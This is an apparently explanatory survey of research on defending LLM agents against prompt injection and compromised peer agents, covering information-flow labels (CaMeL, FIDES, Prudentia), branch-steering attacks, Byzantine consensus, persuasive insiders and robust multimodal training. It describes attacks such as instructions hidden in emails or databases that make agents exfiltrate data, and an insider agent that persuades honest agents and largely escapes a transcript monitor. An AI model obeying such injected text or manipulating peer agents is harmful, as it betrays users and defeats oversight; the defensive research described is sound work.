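In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a much larger drop on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed.

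### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a method from computer security. Software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a sensitive operation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents that plan one step at a time, in a Microsoft system called FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and tries to reduce how often the agent must ask a person for approval.

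The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". A value derived from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so if any of the input is untrusted, everything the model writes is untrusted.

A tool call has one label for the decision to make the call and one for each value passed to the tool. The policy specifies which of these must be trusted. For example, the policy for a messaging tool might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, so the agent can send someone a summary of a web page.

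An agent that read an email directly could no longer take most consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore replaces each untrusted value with a variable name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or to a quarantined model without seeing its value. It can also read the value, but then its context becomes untrusted.

FIDES does not give its planner the policies, so the planner may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to act. Prudentia gives the planner each tool's policy and the current label of the planner's context. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to write down why it needs the contents and which tool calls will follow. If the remaining steps only read information or report to the user, it can open the variable without asking anyone. If it will need to take a consequential action, it can ask the user to endorse the data, which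 changes the label to trusted.

Endorsement can save many approvals. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a user wants the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list from an email. Without endorsement, the user must approve all ten actions individually, but endorsing the email takes one decision. This is less secure, because if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent will carry it out without asking again.

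### Task success and human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, the percentage completed without any approval, and the total number of approvals and endorsements across the completed tasks. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72 / 28 / 59 | 70 / 33 / 49 | 72 / 35 / 52 |
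| Labels, but no hidden variables | 72 / 38 / 39 | 70 / 43 / 35 | 72 / 43 / 40 |
| FIDES | 56 / 50 / 8 | 76 / 53 / 37 | 79 / 57 / 41 |
| Prudentia | 61 / 43 / 24 | 73 / 59 / 19 | 80 / 73 / 7 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia reduced approvals from 52 to 7 and completed more tasks. With GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. The benefit seems to depend on the model's ability to plan around the policies. With o4-mini, Prudentia also used about three to six times as many input tokens as FIDES, although most were cached and therefore cheaper.

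Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing real users, that a person would approve every request in a successful task and reject any action that came from an attack. The results therefore show how often the agent would interrupt someone, but not whether that person would notice a malicious request. Fewer requests may help, since people who see many of them tend to approve without reading.

In a second test, on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for this design because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading any untrusted text.

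### False values in a sound plan

Fixing the plan does not ensure that the values in it are true. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction in one email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent sends. The agent takes only steps the user wanted. A policy could require the summary to be trusted, but then the agent could never summarize an outsider's email.

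False values can also determine which branch the agent takes in a plan with conditions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for many situations. Its plans contained 40 conditions on average, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

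Many of these plans include a step that finds a cookie notice and closes it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, which could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. They then tried two redundant checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first. Attackers could get around the code comparison by changing what the code described, and around the second model by altering the advertisement's pixels. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes setting limits for each path in advance, including which sites and tools the agent may use. This could stop a click on a cookie notice from opening an unapproved site.

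*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an attacker needs to control only one input to falsify a single value, but many inputs to shift an average of reviews or ratings. Voting and fixed plans can therefore work together. A plan for paying an invoice could compare the account number in three separate records. Someone who controls one record could falsify that record but not remove the comparison. A plan that relies on a sensor could also check whether a reading is physically plausible.

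### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks require the agent to choose its steps after reading. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this group, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

Sometimes the planner needs only a small piece of information. If the user says "add a meeting to my calendar if one of these emails asks for one", the quarantined model can answer yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so FIDES can let the planner see it and still act. An attacker can still control the answer, and therefore whether the agent creates a calendar event.

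A to-do list is harder to plan for because the planner cannot list every possible item in advance. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent must repeatedly inspect results and change its approach.

These limits still affect recent models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to every agent in a team that handled industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In Foerster and colleagues' tests of computer use, the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

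Another option is to let the agent plan as it reads and work out afterward what each action depended on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *AgentArmor*, which cut attack success on AgentDojo to 3% and reduced task completion by only about 1%. But it infers the dependencies from a record of the agent's behavior, so it cannot offer the same guarantee as fixing the plan in advance.

### Wrong and missing labels

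A label protects the agent only if the software assigns it correctly and never loses it. Narisetty and colleagues say that none of the systems they reviewed adequately specifies how to assign labels. FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Most systems also trust whatever the user types, so if an attacker persuades the user to paste a malicious message, the planner treats it as a request.

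The published tests mostly avoid this problem. When Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES, they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly, which a developer couldn't ensure without knowing the attacks in advance.

A correct label can disappear when data moves between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The user asked the team to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants, but the database contained an instruction to email the information to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to both Julie and the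 attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, average attack success was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with the fix. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defense. Data saved for later requests needs similar protection, and *SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached to it.

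Garby and colleagues found a subtler fault in CaMeL's label tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the same fault can leave a "trusted" label on a value that depends on untrusted data.

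### Concentrating authority or spreading dependence

Voting spreads the decision over several sources so that the agent can tolerate a bad one, whereas a fixed plan lets only the user's request determine the agent's steps. Bad documents then cannot change which steps the agent takes, however many there are, but a bad request can. The planning model, the tools, and the code that assigns labels and checks policies must also be sound. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an add-on for generating images that secretly copies the user's login key to a remote server. This attack doesn't need to change the plan, because the user wanted the agent to run that tool.

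This conflicts with the principle that no single compromised source should capture the agent. The principle exempts the user's instructions, but only when they reflect what the user really wants. An attacker who takes over the user's account or edits the policy code captures the agent, no matter how many uncompromised documents it reads.

Defenders of the design can reply that a few fixed components are easier to protect than an open-ended set of web pages and emails. A company can require users to log in securely and restrict who may edit the policies. Narisetty and colleagues cite a 1970s standard that software enforcing access rules must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Nobody can verify a large language model in this way, but Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter for agents and proved its information-flow guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked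 proofs. In tests on banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

How much easier the protection must be depends on the alternative. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of three records, independently. The chance of controlling at least two, and so winning a majority vote, is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

A trusted core is safer than a vote among the three records only if it is harder to compromise than the vote. If the records share a weakness, the vote is less safe, so the core does not have to be as strong.

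The core is also weaker if it includes a language model that reads untrusted text. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls with a policy that a language model writes and can update as tool results arrive. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model by describing a malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack and 26% with no defense. This is weak evidence of safety, because they tried only one attack of this kind, on a small model, and the attack's milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey.

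Standard labels make it hard to combine a trusted core with voting. In a more detailed version of the labels, Costa and colleagues list everyone who could have altered a value, and combining two values merges their lists. The median of three thermometers therefore has a longer list than any single reading, although it is harder to falsify. To take agreement into account, a designer would have to add a rule to the policy code that marks a value as trusted when enough separate sources support it. An attacker who could make one source look like several could then use that rule to get a false value marked as trusted.

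## Limiting what a compromised peer agent can change

When several agents work together, each agent's messages are an input source for the others. A compromised agent can do more harm than a bad document because it can send different messages to different agents, reply to objections and change what honest agents pass on. Computer scientists worked out decades ago how many honest participants a group needs when some may send conflicting messages. Their methods are much weaker against a participant that can persuade the others.

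### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell each other what they received. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

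- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

Engineers now call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including different messages to different peers.

Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 therefore has to obey the commander whenever the two orders conflict, and by the same reasoning so does Lieutenant 2. But if the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, one attacks while the other retreats.

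A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same choice. In general, a group that exchanges unsigned messages needs more than 3f participants to tolerate f traitors.

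This rule is stricter than majority voting because several participants must reach the same decision. An agent that reads three records and decides alone needs only two of them to be correct. Signatures also relax the rule. Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors if nobody can forge or alter the commander's order.

Software agents can sign their messages too. Paul and Nandy (2026) report in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* that signing messages and tracking their provenance cut the success of injections between agents by 91% in a six-agent system. But a signature shows only who sent a message, so a compromised agent in the system can still sign a false one.

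### Why language-model agents fit the rule badly

Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals do exactly what the algorithm specifies. A language model instructed to cooperate is not running a fixed algorithm, and its output can vary between runs. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any number. Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and many of the rest ran out of time. The stronger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention traitors and 59.1% when they did, so warning honest agents about attackers can make them less likely to agree.

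Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of attackers. The honest agents often failed to agree even when fewer than a third of the agents were attackers. This is consistent with the classical rule, which guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. Anand and Pappas then added part of such an algorithm, a filter that used the number of attackers, B. It deleted the B highest and B lowest proposals before each honest agent chose its next number, and the rate of agreement rose to nearly 100%. However, the attackers always pushed toward the ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it.

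Persuasion is a more serious problem. In the classical theory, a loyal general who receives a lie stays loyal, so the number of traitors never rises above f. A language model, however, may accept the lie and repeat it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one of them kept asserting the same false answer. They then questioned each honest agent in private, and 44.8% gave the false answer, compared with 0.6% without an attacker. That is about four of the nine honest agents, or about five of all ten agents counting the attacker.

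Adding honest agents did little to reduce the attacker's influence. An honest agent that talked only to the attacker ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% on the same questions in the group of ten, and the difference was not statistically significant. A monitor that reads only the messages would also underestimate the harm. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The honest agents were not instructed to check claims, and agents told to do so might have resisted better.

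### How Self-Anchored Consensus works

Written answers have no highest or lowest value to delete. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore have each agent score the answers it receives. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent's neighbors are the agents it exchanges messages with, and F is the number of unreliable neighbors that each agent should be able to tolerate. The method has five steps:

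1. Each agent answers the question alone and uses its own model to score that answer for correctness, from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbors.
3. It scores each answer it receives in the same way, ignoring any confidence the sender claims.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the lowest, up to F of them.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

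The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. Most of the tests use seven agents and six rounds, which requires 91 model calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

Suppose F is 2, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It drops the answers that scored 0.4 and 0.2 and reads the other three. If every neighbor's answer had scored above 0.7, it would have dropped nothing.

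Lee and colleagues show that if a reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbors, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. An answer that scored below all the reliable ones would be among the F lowest, which the agent removes, because only other unreliable answers could score lower. This guarantee covers only scores, so an answer the agent keeps can still be false. The filter for numbers removes values from both ends of the range, but Self-Anchored Consensus removes only low-scoring answers, so an agent always keeps a false answer that it scores at least as high as its own.

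### Keeping a filtered team connected

Dropping messages can split a team into groups that no longer influence each other. Suppose six agents form two groups of three. All the agents within a group exchange messages, and the links A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3 join the groups. Someone would have to remove three agents to cut this network in two, but each agent has only one neighbor in the other group. If the groups favor different answers and F is 1, every agent may drop the one message from outside its group, and the disagreement never ends.

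Graph robustness measures this weakness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that group. The six-agent network is not 2-robust, because no agent in either group has two neighbors outside it. Adding one link between A1 and B2 makes it 2-robust. A1 and B2 then each have two neighbors in the other group, so each still reads an outside answer after dropping one.

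Self-Anchored Consensus calls for an (F+1)-robust network. In such a network, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after every agent drops up to F neighbors. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives a stricter condition, a (2F+1)-robust network, for the numerical filter, which can drop F values at each end.

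Lee and colleagues also assume that the corruption is F-local, which means that no agent outside the unreliable set has more than F neighbors in it. A large team can contain many more than F unreliable agents if they are spread out. Because these conditions do not ensure that the agents agree or that they are right, Lee and colleagues can set F to 3 in a team of seven, although the classical rule would allow only two traitors.

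### Scored answers and claimed confidence

An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on how confident each agent is. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this confidence by asking the agent or by running a small classifier on its model's internal state. Each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. With the classifier, the group chose correctly every time even when six of the seven agents were faulty, but the tests used only ten hand-picked questions per task. An attacker who controls an agent can make it claim any level of confidence, just as a web page can call itself authoritative.

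Lee and colleagues tested this weakness with an attacker that gave a weak model's poor answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The other six agents were honest, four with a stronger model and two with a weaker one. In the last row of the table, four honest agents faced three attackers. Every agent could message every other. Each cell gives the average accuracy of all the agents, including attackers, in percent, before and after the exchange.

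| Questions and stronger model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 |
| 100 math problems, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 |
| 500 math problems, Qwen3-4B | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 |
| HMMT-25 math contest, GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1 → 5.7 | 57.1 → 53.3 |

The commonsense sample is small, but the gap is wide and has the same direction in all four tests. The tests were less demanding for Self-Anchored Consensus, though, because the attack exploited CP-WBFT's reliance on claimed confidence and was not designed to fool the scoring.

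Self-Anchored Consensus also assumes that each question has a correct answer that the agents can check. A model can check a math answer by reworking the problem, but it cannot verify a supplier's account number by reasoning alone. Lee and colleagues add that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and drop them.

In the contest test, all four honest agents had solved every problem before the exchange, so an immediate vote would have been right every time, by at least four to three. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the better defense, the majority was right on 93.3% of the problems, slightly fewer than an immediate vote would have gotten right.

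### Conformity in debate

In a typical debate, agents answer alone, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then settle the result by majority vote. Agents often change their answers just because someone asks again, so Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this effect separately from peer influence. They gave five copies of GPT-4o 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the others' answers, without their arguments. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

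The number of peers who give an answer strongly affects whether an agent adopts it. When Hao and colleagues controlled which answers an agent saw, it was right 89.2% of the time if three of its four peers were right, but 14.0% of the time if only one was. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that in ordinary debate, agents with a correct minority answer gave way to a wrong majority in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the question set. Training the agents to judge which peers to take into account lowered this to between 12.5% and 18.3%, and made agents with a wrong answer more likely to accept a correct majority.

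The benefits of debate come largely from voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting alone on seven sets of questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0% accuracy, five agents voting without debate averaged 72.4%, and the best form of debate averaged 69.9%.

Debate between agents can be modeled mathematically by giving each agent an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, and for every answer it receives, it adds a ball of that answer's color. Suppose six of its ten balls stand for the correct answer and its peers have similar urns. On average, 60% of the new balls are then correct, so the expected share of correct balls stays at 60% however long the debate lasts.

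An insider that always gives the same wrong answer upsets this balance. If each round adds three honest answers and one from the insider, the expected share of correct balls after one round is

(6 + 3 × 0.6) / 14 ≈ 56%.

After two rounds it is about 53%, and it keeps falling, because the honest agents' answers also get worse.

A final majority vote cannot undo a compromised agent's influence on its peers. Voting limits an attacker to one vote only if the other votes do not depend on the attacker's messages. If the compromised agent has convinced two honest agents, its position gets three votes. The winning margin then no longer shows how many agents an attacker would have to compromise to change the result.

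### A persuasive insider

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of an insider trained to persuade the rest of its team. Three honest agents and the insider debated 400 multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% without the insider to 25.4% with it. The strongest earlier attack had lowered it to 42.8%.

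Ju and colleagues also took a majority vote among only the honest agents. Its accuracy still fell from 69.1% to 25.6%, so excluding the insider from the final vote gave almost no protection. A model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13% of the debates, and wrongly accused some agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no insider.

The table gives the honest agents' accuracy with each defense, in percent. Ju and colleagues adapted the numerical filter to debate for this test.

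| Defense | No insider | With insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| Numerical filter | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Self-Anchored Consensus did much worse here than in its own paper, probably because this insider wrote convincing arguments, which could also earn high scores from the agents that judged them. In a separate game where agents tried to agree on a number, it lowered the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% even without an insider.

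Adversarial training changes the honest agents instead of filtering their messages. Ju and colleagues collected moments from debates under attack by an insider and sampled several replies to each from the honest agents' model. They trained the model to prefer replies that matched the answer the same agent gave without an attack. The trained agents also resisted the strongest earlier attack, with 68.1% accuracy.

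This training rewards an agent for keeping its answer, right or wrong. It could make agents reject good corrections, although their accuracy without an attack did not fall. Ju and colleagues also did not retrain the insider against the trained agents. Several defenses against prompt injection looked strong until researchers designed attacks for them, so the 68.8% may not hold against an adaptive insider.

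Limiting which agents can read a peer's messages may also help. In the number game, the insider had no effect in the networks where it could message only one other agent.

### When to collect the votes

Voting is safest before the agents read one another's messages, because a compromised agent then controls only its own vote. The same margins apply as when an agent answers from each document separately. Honest agents can still make the same mistakes if they are built on the same model.

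Voting before any discussion loses little accuracy when every agent has the information it needs. Across the 4,900 questions in Hao and colleagues' main test, the majority was right 76.2% of the time before discussion and 77.4% after a debate. It was also right 77.4% of the time when the agents reconsidered alone, and debate used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate turned 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong. A designer can therefore skip the debate and have each agent check its own answer before voting.

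Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, also keep the agents that write answers from communicating with each other. Separate evaluator agents score every answer, and the software combines their scores using the geometric median, so a dishonest minority of evaluators has limited influence. But a persuasive answer could still mislead the honest evaluators who read it. The simulated attackers were crude, inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

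Voting early reduces accuracy much more when each agent has only part of the evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes four agents choosing where to evacuate people. The facts they all share favor the wrong places. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. On three tasks like this, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it. When the agents had all the facts from the start, they were right 73.3% of the time.

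Discussion recovered less than a third of what the agents lost by not having all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The agents mostly repeated what everyone already knew and did not ask what the others knew.

For such tasks, it is better for agents to share the evidence first and then vote without seeing one another's conclusions. They should pass on original records rather than summaries, because facts get lost in discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), only 46.5% of the critical facts remained after three rounds without an attacker, and 19.3% remained with one. Yet GPT-4.1 recognized every false claim in that test when it had the complete news article. However, sharing records exposes every agent to any instruction or false fact that an insider adds to the records. Voting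 also can't check a fact that only one agent can supply.

If a task does require discussion, the software can collect votes before and after it. For a payment, it could require a majority for the same account number both times and, if the majorities differ, ask a person to check. An insider could then delay a payment by changing the honest agents' minds, but could not redirect it if most of them had the right account number before the discussion.

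## Training a model not to lean on one input

Adversarial training made debating agents harder to mislead, and training can also keep a model that reads several inputs together from depending too heavily on one. Dependency regularization is any change to training that penalizes or disrupts such reliance. Most research on it concerns robots, vehicles and video, where the inputs are images, depth measurements and sound. For language models, the nearest equivalent is training them to rank instructions by source.

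### How reliance on one input develops

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples. If one input is enough to get nearly all the examples right, the model has few errors left from which to learn to use the others. The input it relies on is often the most informative one, such as a robot's camera, but it does not have to be. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) argue in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* that a model comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest. They cite earlier research on models that answer questions about pictures, some of which ignored the picture and guessed from the wording of the question.

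Wu and colleagues trained a model to recognize hand gestures from color images and depth images. The model had one branch for each kind of image, and the branches exchanged information. To see how much each branch depended on the other, the researchers replaced the information it received with an average over the training data and calculated

(accuracy with the information − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the information.

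The result was 0.63 for the color branch, which means it lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth images. The result for the depth branch was 0.01, so the model gained almost nothing from the color images.

Chance also affects which input a network learns to rely on. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves, for a mathematical model of training on two inputs, that random starting values influence which input first activates a given part of the network. That part then learns only from the input that activated it first.

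Wu and colleagues designed a training method that tracks how fast the model is learning from each input and steers training toward the underused one. This improved accuracy on new examples in three datasets. However, their measure is a form of removal influence, so it does not show how much harm a false input could do.

### Training against the worst single source

Kim and Ghosh show why adding random noise to all of a model's inputs during training gives poor protection when only one source is bad.

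Suppose the correct output is 2a + 6b + 8c. Source 1 reports a and c, and source 2 reports b and c. As in the earlier two-source example, the model can split c's weight of 8 between the sources in any way and still be exactly right on clean data. Let g₁ be the weight the model puts on source 1's report of c, and g₂ the weight on source 2's. If each value source 1 reports has an independent random error with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 2² + g₁². If source 2's values have these errors instead, it is 6² + g₂².

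| Split of c's weight (g₁ and g₂) | Error if source 1 is noisy | Error if source 2 is noisy | Error if both are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 20 | 52 | 72 |
| 6 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Training with noise on both sources minimizes the error in the last column, so it splits the weight evenly. Source 2 can then do much more harm than source 1. Kim and Ghosh propose a different loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize), which counts only the most damaging source:

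loss = max over i of the error when only source i is noisy.

This shifts c's weight toward source 1 until both sources can do equal harm. The worst-case error with one noisy source falls from 52 to 40, but the error with two noisy sources rises from 72 to 80. The better choice therefore depends on how many sources the designer expects to fail at once.

The loss equalizes harm where it can, which may leave the model relying on its sources very unevenly for c. If b's weight were 12 instead of 6, source 2 could do so much damage through b alone that the best model would take c entirely from source 1.

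An attacker would choose the errors deliberately. If the attacker can shift each reported number by up to 1, source 1 can move the output by 2 + g₁ and source 2 by 6 + g₂. Together they can move it by 16 however c's weight is split, so training against attacks on both sources doesn't favor any split. A split of 6 and 2 would limit each source to 8, but a split of 0 and 8 would let source 2 move the output by 14. Kim and Ghosh show for a similar classifier that training against attacks on both sources can produce the best split in a case like this, but only their loss favors it.

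In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which weights handle the shared information, so Kim and Ghosh train the model on alternating clean and noisy batches. For each noisy batch, they add noise to each source in turn, compare the resulting errors and update the model using the largest. A version that needs less computation skips the comparison and adds noise to the sources in rotation.

The method was tested on a system that locates cars in three dimensions using a camera and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The system combined the two sources either by averaging their features (the patterns the network extracts from each input) or through a layer that learns which features to mix. The table gives detection scores out of 100 for cases of moderate difficulty, first on clean data and then with noise added to whichever source lowered the score more.

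| Training | Averaging | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73 / 42 | 68 / 54 |
| Noise on both sources | 67 / 53 | 65 / 58 |
| Worst single source | 67 / 62 | 65 / 60 |

With averaging, the new loss recovered most of the points lost to noise but lowered the score on clean data by about six points. It also reduced the gap between the two sources' scores under noise from 22 points to 3. With learned mixing, it improved little on ordinary noise training, and on easy cases it scored 68 against 74 for ordinary noise training. The network's structure can therefore matter as much as the loss. These tests used the same kind of random noise as training, which is a much weaker challenge than an attacker.

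### Finding the odd source out

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on models with three inputs and found that two clean inputs did not outweigh an attacked one. A model that recognized kitchen activities from images, motion and sound was right 30% of the time on clean data, and 0% after an attack on any one of the three. Averaging the predictions from separate models did no better, since one extreme score can shift the average.

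Yang and colleagues' defense trains part of the model to work out which input disagrees with the others:

1. A separate network for each input extracts its features. These networks stay as they were after ordinary training.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features and gives four probabilities, one that each input is the bad one and one that all three are sound.
3. Four small networks each combine the features differently. Three of them leave out one input each, and the fourth uses everything.
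4. The model averages the four results, weighted by the probabilities from step 2. If the camera looks suspect, the result that leaves out the camera gets the most weight.

During training, the software attacks one input at a time, using full knowledge of the current model. It trains the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked input, and it trains the other new parts to give the right answer despite the attack. For the car-detection model, this training changed only about 3% of the parameters.

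The next table gives car-detection scores, again out of 100. The inputs were a camera image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. Yang and colleagues adapted the version of Kim and Ghosh's method that corrupts the sources in rotation. The last row gives scores for models that never had the attacked input, as if someone had identified it perfectly.

| Method | No attack | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Camera-pair depth attacked |
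|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Kim and Ghosh, adapted | 71 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Odd-one-out | 91 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Attacked input left out | – | 90 | 93 | 93 |

The attacks were as well informed as those used in training, so these results are better evidence than a test with random noise would be. They also suggest that training on bad inputs is not enough by itself, since the adapted method was trained on them and still failed. The odd-one-out model could also stop using the attacked input.

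The defense's success depends on how much information the inputs share. The network correctly identified the attacked input in 94–98% of car-detection cases, but in only 73–89% of kitchen videos, where images, motion and sound carry more distinct information. With the defense, accuracy on the kitchen videos under attack was 17–22%, compared with 22–26% for models without the attacked input. In a third test, models used film reviewers' words, voices and faces to judge whether their reviews were positive or negative. Replacing one word per sentence lowered an ordinary model's accuracy from 80% to 40%, worse than guessing, and the defense raised it to 66%.

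The method needs at least three inputs, because a mismatch between two does not show which is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested only attackers who make small changes, such as shifting each pixel in the car images by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, and not one who replaces a whole image with a different, realistic one. Even when the odd-one-out network is 95% sure, the attacked input affects the remaining 5% of the weighted average, so the design sets no firm limit on that input's influence.

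### Targeted Modality Dropout

A simpler approach is modality dropout, which hides a kind of input (a modality), such as vision or sound, during training so that the model learns to work without it. Modality dropout usually chooses which input to hide at random. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura et al., 2026) instead hides the input that the model currently relies on most.

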